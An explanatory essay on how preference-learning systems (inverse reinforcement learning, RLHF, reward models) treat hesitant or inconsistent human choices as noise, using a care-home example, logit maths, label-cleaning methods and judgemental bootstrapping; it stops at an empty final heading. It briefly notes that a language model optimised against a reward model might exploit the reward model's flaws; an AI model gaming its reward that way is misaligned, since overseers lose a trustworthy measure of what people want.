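# Learning preferences from inconsistent behaviour, and whether optimising systems treat hesitation and conflict as noise

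## What it means to learn preferences from choices

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. Navigation apps learn from the routes drivers take, and companies train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they like better. In both cases, the system works out a numerical objective from the choices, without anyone writing the goal down in advance, and then acts to score as high on it as it can.

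Preferences are hard to learn from choices because people choose one thing on Monday and the opposite on Thursday, hesitate, and want things that cannot both happen. Learning systems usually treat such behaviour as noise, meaning variation that they attribute to chance and leave out of their objective. This is often clearly right, since people do press wrong buttons. But some reversals and delays may be part of a person's preferences, or show that she does not yet know what she wants, and a system that discards those will pursue an objective that does not quite match hers.

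Suppose a woman is asked on ten occasions whether her father should move into a care home. She says yes six times and no four times, and she is slow to answer every time. As far as anyone recording her answers can see, nothing important changes between occasions. What does she prefer?

### Preference, utility and the evidence of choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferring X to Y as rating X above Y from one's own point of view, whether or not X is in fact better. Utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options have higher numbers. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately and that economists should make do with rankings.

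Economists still needed a way to find out someone's ranking. Paul Samuelson recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), that by the mid-1930s the theory that people maximise their satisfaction was nearly circular, because the proof offered was that they would otherwise have acted differently. Samuelson wanted an observation that could show the theory to be false, and found one by comparing what a person buys on two shopping trips.

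Suppose tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £1, and a shopper buys four packets of tea and one of coffee. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one of tea and four of coffee. She spent £9 each week, when the other basket would have cost £6. So she could have afforded either basket in both weeks, but she chose a different one each time. If she would rather have more of each drink than less, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both purchases. Samuelson's condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, rules this pattern out. Hendrik Houthakker later extended it to longer chains of choices.

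The revealed-preference assumption is that what a person chooses, given what else she could have had, shows what she prefers. Samuelson intended his first version, in 1938, to do without mental states altogether. Ten years later, he wrote that a consumer's market behaviour reveals a pattern of preference, "if there is such a consistent pattern". The care-home case depends on whether that condition holds.

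Under the simplest rule for inferring preferences from choices, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she ever chooses X when Y is available. The woman has said both yes and no when either answer was available, so the rule counts each answer as at least as good as the other and concludes that she is indifferent. She may be, but people who are indifferent between two options do not usually agonise over which to choose.

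A choice is also distinct from the preference behind it. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman insist that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions that depend on beliefs as well. If the woman says yes because she wrongly thinks the home has a night nurse, her answer reflects that belief as much as what she wants. A choice can also look inconsistent only because the observer has left out relevant details of the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl but takes it when there is an orange there too. This looks like a reversal if the options are described only as taking or leaving an apple, but she is politely avoiding taking the last piece.

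### Completeness and transitivity

Two conditions have to hold before anyone can write a person's preferences as utilities.

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or considers them equally good. Real people's preferences are very often incomplete, mostly without harm. Someone who knows which of five dishes she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Reflection would often lead to only one possible ranking, because the person already had that ranking without having worked it out. In other cases, reflection could lead to any of several rankings, and in some it could not produce one at all. Some people, asked whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, will have no answer however long they think.

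Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump, which goes back to an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she favours. She starts with A. A dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier swaps, but a collector who noticed the pattern might well stop.

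A person can also break transitivity without being foolish. For example, a drinker might be offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so she is indifferent between the two cups in each adjacent pair. Yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last, in which case her indifference is not transitive.

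A utility function represents someone's preferences when it gives A a higher number than B exactly when she prefers A to B. This is possible only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Any two numbers can be compared, and those comparisons are transitive, so a system that gives every option a single number produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever her own preferences are like. If her preferences are incomplete, the numbers can still match every preference she has, but they will also rank pairs of options that she has not ranked.

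### From choices to a reward function to action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function here is the utility that a learning system infers or receives and then tries to maximise. It is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for wiping a table. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), addresses the reverse problem of recovering a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

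In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), designers typically begin by describing the setting: the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her, and how each action changes the situation. They then record what she does, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is optimal or close to it. Many reward functions usually pass this test, so the algorithm needs a further principle for choosing one. The system uses the chosen function to decide its own actions, including in situations that the recordings do not cover.

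The largest published use is in Google Maps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting routes scored 16 to 24 per cent better on a global measure of route quality.

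Before a learner can search for a reward function, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce her choices, including her errors. Ng and Russell assumed that choices are optimal. But an optimal chooser does the same thing every time she faces the same situation, unless options tie, and the woman in the care-home case does not. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to explain such variation. Economists suppose that she responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a bad night or a phone call from her brother, so that each answer was the best one for her at that moment. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats the variation as error in her optimising. For a single yes-or-no question, both approaches give the same formula, the logit model, in which the option with the higher utility is more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. The same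 fitted numbers are therefore consistent both with her being right all ten times and with some of her answers being mistakes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgements instead of recorded behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences between its outputs and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Developers now use RLHF alongside other training methods, and it remains the main way to fit a model to tastes that are hard to put into words.

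Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use one comparison to explain how a language model is trained on human preferences. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that it is worth checking, since political positions change. The person prefers the second answer. A reward model scores each answer, and training on many thousands of such pairs adjusts the scores so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would predict the same choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe the whole procedure as turning "noisy human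 preference data into a latent utility function".

The record of each comparison contains very little information. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learned simulators, describes a format in which the label takes one of three values: the first option is better, the second is better, or the two are equally good. There is no separate label for a person who cannot say which is better, and the label does not record how long she took to answer.

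This process gives yes the higher score for the care-home answers, because yes won six comparisons out of ten. A system that simply maximises the score will then recommend the care home every time, even though the woman said no four times out of ten. The data used for fitting also leave out how slowly she answered.

### Six readings of the same ten answers

Whether that recommendation serves her depends on why she answered as she did. At least six explanations fit the record.

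- She mildly prefers the care home, and chance did the rest: she was tired, or distracted, or misheard.
- Some of her answers were mistakes by her own standards. She said no, for instance, because she had misread the fees, and would take it back if someone showed her the right figure.
- She has a systematic bias, a departure from her best choice that recurs in a predictable direction. She might say yes whenever the question comes straight after an exhausting visit, and give that one afternoon more weight than she thinks it deserves.
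- She is ambivalent. She wants her father to be safe and she wants to keep a promise that he could stay at home, she wants both of these all the time, and her answer depends on which is uppermost.
- She cannot rank the options: neither is better, and they are not equally good either.
- She has no settled view, and makes up an answer each time someone asks.

These causes of inconsistency can overlap. A woman torn between safety and a promise may also have misread the fees. Her hesitation does not clearly identify the cause, since people are slow when a choice is close, when it is painful and when they are forming an opinion from scratch. The causes also call for quite different responses. Averaging her answers makes sense if they differ by chance. If she misread the fees, somebody should show her the correct figure, and if she has no view yet, she may need time more than a recommendation.

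### The dispute

One side holds that optimisation erases meaningful inconsistency. This view draws on philosophers who doubt that people already have a complete ranking of their options when they choose. Robert Nozick thought that reasons have no fixed weights until the process of deciding assigns them. Isaac Levi argued that a person can reasonably stop deliberating and act without resolving the conflict between their values. If they are right, the four noes may reflect a consideration that still matters to the woman after she has said yes. Someone who knew she was torn might look for a third option, such as a trial stay or a carer who comes in at night, but a score that ranks yes above no would not lead a system to look for one.

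The other side holds that most inconsistency is error, and that people would gladly be rid of it. Nobody wants a navigation app to reproduce their wrong turns, and the stamp collector would presumably like her thirty cents back. Philosophers who tie a person's welfare to her preferences seldom mean whatever she chooses. Richard Arneson means the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, if she were calm, fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. On this view, the woman's ten answers are poor measurements of one underlying preference, and pooling them helps her because the pooled answer is more reliable than one she gives on a bad afternoon. Treating every reversal as meaningful would also be impractical, since a learner that did so could explain any record of choices and would therefore learn nothing from it.

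Those who think optimisation erases too much and those who think most inconsistency is error can both accept that some people misread forms and others are truly torn. They disagree about how common each case is, and about whether a system given only people's choices could ever distinguish the two. Arneson's standard does not settle the second question because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual ones.

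## How a fitted objective turns inconsistency into noise

Whether an answer counts as noise depends on the fitted model. Noise is the variation in a person's answers that the model does not explain by her preferences and circumstances. Suppose the woman in the care-home case says yes after a visit that went badly and no after one that went well. A model that includes the visits explains her reversals and leaves no noise, but a learner whose model includes only the question puts them down to chance.

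The economists' view, which owes much to Daniel McFadden, is that such reversals have causes the observer cannot see. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts this with the view of the psychologists Louis Thurstone and R. Duncan Luce, who treated choice as inherently probabilistic, so that the same person in the same situation might choose either option.

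### The logit model

Luce reached the logit model in 1959 from an assumption about odds. If someone is three times as likely to choose tea as coffee, she is still three times as likely to when juice is on offer too. It follows that every option has a positive number, and that the chance of her choosing an option is its share of the total. If utility is the logarithm of that number, then

P(yes) = exp(u_yes) / (exp(u_yes) + exp(u_no))

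The odds of yes are the exponential of the gap between the two utilities. The woman's odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5, so the fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

McFadden derived the same formula from a random utility model. Each option's utility has a part that the analyst can model and a part that the analyst cannot see, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The logit model follows if the unseen parts are independent and have an extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. In this derivation, the 0.41 is the gap between the modelled parts relative to the size of the unseen influences, so if both doubled, she would still say yes six times in ten. The number could therefore describe a woman who hardly cares either way, or one with weighty considerations on both sides.

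Decision Science News describes Luce's axiom as a deliberately simple, testable theory that Luce did not present as the correct account of choice. He intentionally left out the similarity of the options, the context, and response time. The care-home case shows the effect of leaving out similarity. Suppose a second home opens that is almost identical to the first. Luce's assumption keeps the odds between the first home and no move at 6 to 4, and the second home should be chosen as often as the first, so the split becomes 6 to 6 to 4. The chance that her father stays where he is falls from 40 per cent to 25, although she has learned nothing new about whether he should move.

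*The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) derives the logit formula from several conditions, including that relative choice probabilities do not depend on how the options are presented or on how good a third option is. Both conditions seem to fail in typical experiments.

### From a slight lean to a fixed answer

A system that simply maximises utility recommends the care home every time, whether the gap is 0.41 or 4.1.

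In RLHF, the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point softens this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty and works as a temperature. If the system starts with an even split between yes and no, the odds of yes become 1.5^(1/β).

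| Temperature β | Odds of yes | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

Developers choose the temperature without regard to how torn this particular woman is. A temperature of 1 reproduces her split, but it isn't obviously the respectful setting, because on any given day she would get a flat yes or a flat no, chosen by something like a weighted coin toss. At any temperature, the system can reply "you seem torn about this" only if that reply is one of the options and has a good score.

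### Why a pause looks like a waste of time

The same framework leads to an argument that hesitation is inefficient. It needs three premises:

1. One number for each outcome captures everything that matters about the choice.
2. Time is a cost, so reaching the same outcome later is worth less.
3. The system knows the numbers.

Deciding now is then worth u(yes), and deciding after a pause is worth u(yes) minus whatever is lost by waiting. Since the numbers are already known, the pause cannot change which option is better, so the best length for it is zero.

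The argument is valid, and its conclusion is close to true for a navigation app, because a driver at a junction wants the next turn and gains little from the app taking longer to choose it.

The premise about a single number is weaker in the care home case. The number is assigned to an outcome, such as the father living in the home, regardless of how she reached the decision. But she may want to be able to tell him that she did not rush. A designer could include this, since a reward function can score a whole sequence of events as well as its end. However, a designer who fits the function only to her yeses and noes cannot estimate how much this matters to her.

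Taking longer to decide often has drawbacks. The home may give the room to someone else, and people also limit how much they deliberate. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) model a chooser who weighs the value of the outcomes against the effort of making choices less random. Such a person chooses imprecisely because more precision isn't worth the extra effort. On this account, the woman's noes could be imprecise answers she accepts to avoid agonising further, and a system that decided for her would save her the effort. This account fits someone who answers quickly and moves on better than it fits a woman who takes a long time over every answer and still ends up divided.

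Developers can also penalise pausing without meaning to. They often use one language model to grade another's replies, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how such graders treat vague requests in *Diverging Preferences*. Replies that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. In a benchmark of real user requests, they found six cases in which a model had asked for clarification, and the grader marked it down in five. Six cases are very few, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that a grader given only one reply can assess the delay a question causes but not the better answer it might have led to.

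The weakest premise is that the system has the correct numbers. Ten answers are not much evidence. If the woman had no preference and each answer were a fair coin toss, she would still say yes six or more times in about 38 per cent of such records. A learner that keeps a range of possible gaps, instead of a single estimate, can allow for the true gap being negative. Waiting or asking might then change what it does, so the benefits can outweigh the drawbacks.

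This is a good reply to the efficiency argument, but if the learner's behavioural model attributes the woman's split answers to chance, its uncertainty will protect her hesitation only while data are scarce. Suppose someone asks her a thousand times and she says yes six hundred times. The standard error of the gap falls from about 0.65 to about 0.06. The learner is now almost sure that the gap is close to 0.41 and has hardly any reason to wait, although she is as torn as ever. The learner would have a lasting reason to pause only if its model allowed for some cause of the split that it could still discover.

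### Many people fitted as one

The record of six yeses and four noes could also come from ten different women, each asked once and each quite certain. The logit model would give the same gap of 0.41. Pooling the data therefore makes consistent people who disagree with each other look like one undecided person.

Economists once worked in a similar way. *Economic Choices* (McFadden, 2000) describes how, before the 1960s, they usually explained market data as the behaviour of one representative agent. McFadden's models started instead from differences in taste. In an article for ACCESS Magazine, he described reasoning that people facing the same prices would choose differently, and that the spread of their tastes would produce predictable probabilities of choice.

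McFadden tested the idea on the BART railway in the San Francisco Bay Area before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden admitted that their forecast was right partly for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use buses. A model can therefore predict the shares correctly and still be wrong about why people choose. This may not matter to a railway planner, who mainly needs the shares, but it matters a good deal to a system that advises one traveller.

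*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who is answering, which instructions they had, what day it was, or a passing error of judgement. Its main theorem shows that when there is hidden context and the data cover every pair of options equally, the scores fitted by standard preference learning rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

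If we ignore a small penalty on large scores, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with more wins gets the higher score.

With only two options, this is majority rule, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of families prefer a care home to a night carer, and a night carer to leaving the father without help. The other 40 per cent like the night carer best, then no help, then the care home. The care home wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other options. The night carer wins 40 per cent against the care home and 100 per cent against no help, an average of 70 per cent. So the night carer gets the highest score, although most families would choose the care home over it. If the developers had left the no-help option out of the data,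 the care home would have come first.

Borda count also does not directly account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 10 units. On average, B is ahead by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, each person always picks the option she prefers, so A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. A's fitted score is therefore 0.41 higher than B's, the same lead that yes had in the care-home case.

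But the result reverses if people choose according to the logit model. Those with a mild preference for A then pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while those with a strong preference for B almost always pick B. A's share is 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44 per cent, and B wins. The mild group's inconsistency is the only evidence in the data that their preference is weak. If a developer corrected all their labels to match their true preferences, A would win again.

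There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Even with logit choosers, the fitted gap in B's favour is only about 0.25, far short of 3.4, so most of the information about strength is still lost. The calculation also needs a common scale on which one person's 10 is ten times another's 1. Consistency is an unreliable guide to that scale, since a person may choose consistently because she is careful rather than because she has a strong preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

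According to the paper's theory, pooling is harmless if the hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and that distribution is not too oddly shaped. The fitted scores then rank options by their average utility. Tiredness that affects every comparison alike would probably meet these conditions, but income would not if it affects some options much more than others. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students to say less about a grant for poor students. The paper also proves that no method that deterministically learns one utility function from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

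A learner can detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each reply a range of scores instead of a single one, and applied them to HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful reply in one part of the dataset and the more harmless reply in the other. In one version of the method, differences between the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpful part and 77 per cent on the harmless part. The figure fell to 53 per cent on the two combined, because mixing two sets of instructions had made the labels look much more random than they were.

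Keeping the range also reduced errors on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored each reply by the low end of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies.

### Cleaning the labels

Developers usually try to remove conflicting labels from training data instead. They commonly keep the majority's verdict when several people have judged the same pair. The public version of HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, leaves out examples with high disagreement.

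When each item has only one label, developers have to guess which labels are wrong. Some train a model and drop the examples it fits worst, on the theory that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Others use robust losses, training objectives that limit the influence of bad labels. Others estimate how likely each label is to be the reverse of what the annotator meant, and correct for it.

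Xu and colleagues cite a finding that a 10 per cent increase in reversed labels can cut performance by 30 per cent, measured by how often a model's replies beat a rival's. Their method assumes that people first judge according to the logit model, and that something external, such as a distraction, then reverses some of the labels. It estimates the chance of a reversal from the length of the replies, how improbable they are under the language model, and how far apart their scores are. A label with an estimated 50 per cent chance of being reversed has no effect on training. Above 50 per cent, training pushes in the opposite direction, as if the annotator had chosen the other reply. The three features used in the estimate are meant to pick out comparisons that are hard to judge, so if the estimates work as intended, the method will discount people's judgements most on the questions they find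 hardest.

The woman's answers show the difficulty with this. Let p be the chance that she truly favours yes on a given occasion, and ε the chance that her answer comes out reversed. The share of recorded yeses is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which has to equal 0.6. This holds if she favours yes 60 per cent of the time and never slips, if she always favours yes and slips 40 per cent of the time, or if she always favours no and slips 60 per cent of the time. The ten answers fit all three cases equally well, so correcting them requires an assumption from elsewhere.

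*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption explicit. Optimal transport is a mathematical method that matches one collection of things to another with the smallest total mismatch. Here it matches labelled replies to a model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the predicted score. The method needs to match only part of the data, so it leaves out the examples with the largest mismatch. In practice, these tend to be replies whose labels disagree with those of similar replies.

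The paper estimates a "noise ratio" for each dataset to decide how much of it to leave out. The ratio is about 39 per cent for HH-RLHF and 48 per cent for SHP, another widely used dataset of human preferences, but less than 7 per cent for each of three others. If 48 per cent of yes-or-no labels were wrong, the labels would be scarcely more informative than coin tosses.

But nobody checked whether the labels behind these figures were wrong. Cleanlab, a software package, flagged them because a trained classifier strongly predicted different ones. The figures therefore measure how often labels are hard to predict from the text, which can happen for several reasons besides error. The method scores replies one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two replies somebody preferred, and a good reply can lose to a slightly better one. HH-RLHF also mixes the two sets of instructions that Siththaranjan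 and colleagues studied, so a reply may count as good under one and bad under the other. Nobody has shown how much of the 39 per cent these two causes explain, but neither involves a mistake by an annotator.

More basically, Pan and colleagues assume that every reply has one true score, whoever is judging, and they count any label that differs from it as noise. If two people disagree about a reply, at least one of them must then be wrong. Pan and colleagues also assume that replies with similar meanings have similar true scores. In the care home, where all ten labels belong to the same question, the four noes would be the obvious candidates for removal. Removing them would leave only the six yeses, and the fitted gap would grow from 0.41 without limit, turning a slight lean towards yes into complete certainty.

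The experiments do show that the method reduces the effect of wrong labels. The researchers reversed some of the labels in three datasets with low estimated noise and tested whether the trained model could predict the original ones. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the average squared error was 0.063 on one dataset, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, and 0.057 on another, compared with 0.089. The researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had reversed them. The tests did not include HH-RLHF or SHP, the two datasets where the interpretation of the noise matters most.

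*CleanRM*, a later paper by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), says that noise rates are generally "unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone", and adds a small set of labels known to be clean, which might come from expert audits or repeated annotation. This is an improvement when the experts are checking facts, but the paper's own example shows a case where it is not. A person who needs support receives two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. The paper grants that neither quality always matters more, yet it supposes that the "true preference" favours the practical reply and that annotators who value empathy therefore add noise. An expert who labelled that pair would be making a value judgement, and the method would then apply that judgement to everyone else's labels.

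### What annotators disagree about

How often cleaning goes wrong depends on why people disagree, which Zhang and colleagues examined. They obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people had compared or rated the same replies. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2.

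The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and recorded one or more causes for each. Length was the most common, contributing to 38 per cent of cases in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Vague requests contributed to 20 and 22 per cent. For instance, when one user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one reply described what such a server does and the other started acting like one. Factual mistakes and other defects in the replies, which annotators can miss or take more or less seriously, contributed to 14 per cent of cases in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Overall, the researchers attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements at least partly to matters such as length, complexity and vague requests.

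These percentages are approximate. The samples were small, and when three of the authors independently classified the same examples, their agreement was only moderate (about 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the classification would have to be very inaccurate for annotators' mistakes to be the main cause.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the scores of two replies about as widely when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's. The logit formula alone doesn't require this, since a pair that divides people evenly should get a score gap near zero. The trained models had evidently not learned to recognise from the text which pairs would divide people. Using the size of the gap to pick out divisive pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a spread of scores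 did better, though far from perfectly.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that even asking people for the better reply hides their agreement that more than one is acceptable. They gave 20 Malaysian participants 107 prompts on locally sensitive matters, with three replies to each, and had three people judge whether each reply was acceptable. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the wider federation formed. A system that rewards only the most popular reply would learn one date and drop the other.

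The 79 per cent figure shows that people found many replies acceptable, but it cannot show that their judgements reflected coherent points of view. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the replies they saw. If every judgement had been random, with an independent 65 per cent chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Evidence of coherence therefore has to come from the reasons participants wrote down. Ranking one reply below another also need not imply that the lower-ranked reply is unacceptable. The harm comes later, if a system trained on the ranking stops producing the lower-ranked reply at all.

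Cleaning is justified when someone can show that a label is wrong without relying on the fact that most people disagree with it. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m. and a reply moves it to 2 p.m., an annotator who preferred that reply has almost certainly misread something. Cleaning is also justified when a worker clicks at random or misses a mistake in a calculation. These labels can be checked against the request, the worker's other answers or the arithmetic. A preference between a short answer and a long one has no comparable check, and the minority's labels stand out only because fewer people chose them.

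Developers who remove a disputed comparison from the data entirely, as in the public HelpSteer2 release, at least avoid teaching the model that one side was right, but the model will still score similar pairs by extrapolating from cases where people agreed. Removing only the minority's labels is worse, because the model then learns from data that shows no disagreement.

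## When inconsistency is a mistake worth removing

It is harder to see how a preference could be wrong than how a label on a sum could be, because preferences vary from person to person, while a sum has the same answer whoever does it. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that his own choices between gambles broke a rule he believed in. He changed one of the choices and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error", although he granted that in one important sense preferences "cannot be in error".

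Building on Savage's idea, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it once she understood the rule and what she had chosen. More generally, a mistake is a choice that fails by the chooser's own standards. This avoids the awkwardness of telling people they prefer something they didn't choose. In Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*, one of the two economists says it "sounds crazy" to tell someone who picks apples that she really likes oranges more.

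Several kinds of evidence could show that the woman in the care-home case had made such a mistake. She might take back some of her ten answers after seeing them side by side. This is good evidence, though people sometimes back down only because somebody has questioned them. She might change her answer after learning the correct fees, which is better evidence because anyone can check the fees. Or her answer might depend on something she calls irrelevant, such as whether the form lists yes or no first, which would show that at least one of her answers is mistaken, but not yet which one. A record of six yeses and four noes contains none of this evidence, which comes from talking to her, informing her or varying the question.

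### Models that beat the people they copy

The best evidence for removing inconsistency comes from forecasting. In judgemental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past judgements and then uses the formula in place of the expert. The formula is usually more accurate than the expert, even though the researcher fits it without using the correct answers.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists based their ratings on each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each score. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. The gap is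 small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 23 were still more accurate.

Goldberg's explanation is that psychologists get bored, tired and distracted, so they would rate the same patient differently on another day. The resulting errors are unrelated to the patient, and over hundreds of ratings, those that push ratings up roughly cancel those that push them down. A formula fitted to all the ratings therefore captures the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and applies it to every patient alike.

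An equation from the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker shows when this works:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here G measures how well the psychologist's weights match the best possible weights. Rₑ measures how well a linear formula can predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a linear formula can predict the psychologist's ratings. C measures whether the psychologist's departures from her own formula reflect something true about the patients that a linear formula misses.

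The accuracy of the formula alone is G × Rₑ. For the average psychologist, that was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Departing from the formula multiplied this by 0.77, reducing it to 0.24. The true information in those departures then added back about 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. So the departures contained some insight, but they lowered accuracy overall.

Averaging across people helped even more. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and fitting a formula to that mean brought no further gain. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Part of that gap probably comes from errors that the psychologists shared. Averaging cannot cancel an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and bootstrapping keeps whatever is consistent in the judgments, including the mistakes.

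The pattern holds well beyond psychiatry. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's average accuracy was 0.55, and their formulas averaged 0.64. The formulas were more accurate on average in every type of task. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, since they calculated it from the equation without testing each formula on new cases. But *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a review of forecasting studies, also found that the formulas were more accurate than the experts in eight of eleven comparisons and less accurate in one.

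### Noise audits and bail

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein apply this argument to companies and courts. They use "noise" to mean unwanted differences between judgements that ought to agree. Calling a difference noise in this sense implies that it should not exist, which is a stronger claim than saying that a model cannot explain it.

In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same case separately, and their answers are compared to see how far apart they are. At one insurance company, the prices that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55 per cent. Executives had expected about 10 per cent. A gap like that is hard to defend, because neither the company nor its customers want the price to depend on which underwriter handles the file.

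An audit of this kind mostly measures disagreement between people, so each underwriter might still be perfectly consistent. The economist Mullainathan distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency in American courts: different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting how the defendant will behave if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Mullainathan and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to make the same prediction. They estimated that following its predictions could cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by about 40 per cent without increasing crime.

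These figures come from simulations and are hard to produce because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on differences in how many people judges release when given similar cases. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, much as Goldberg had done with the psychologists. They concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as if it were signal.

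### The defence of discretion

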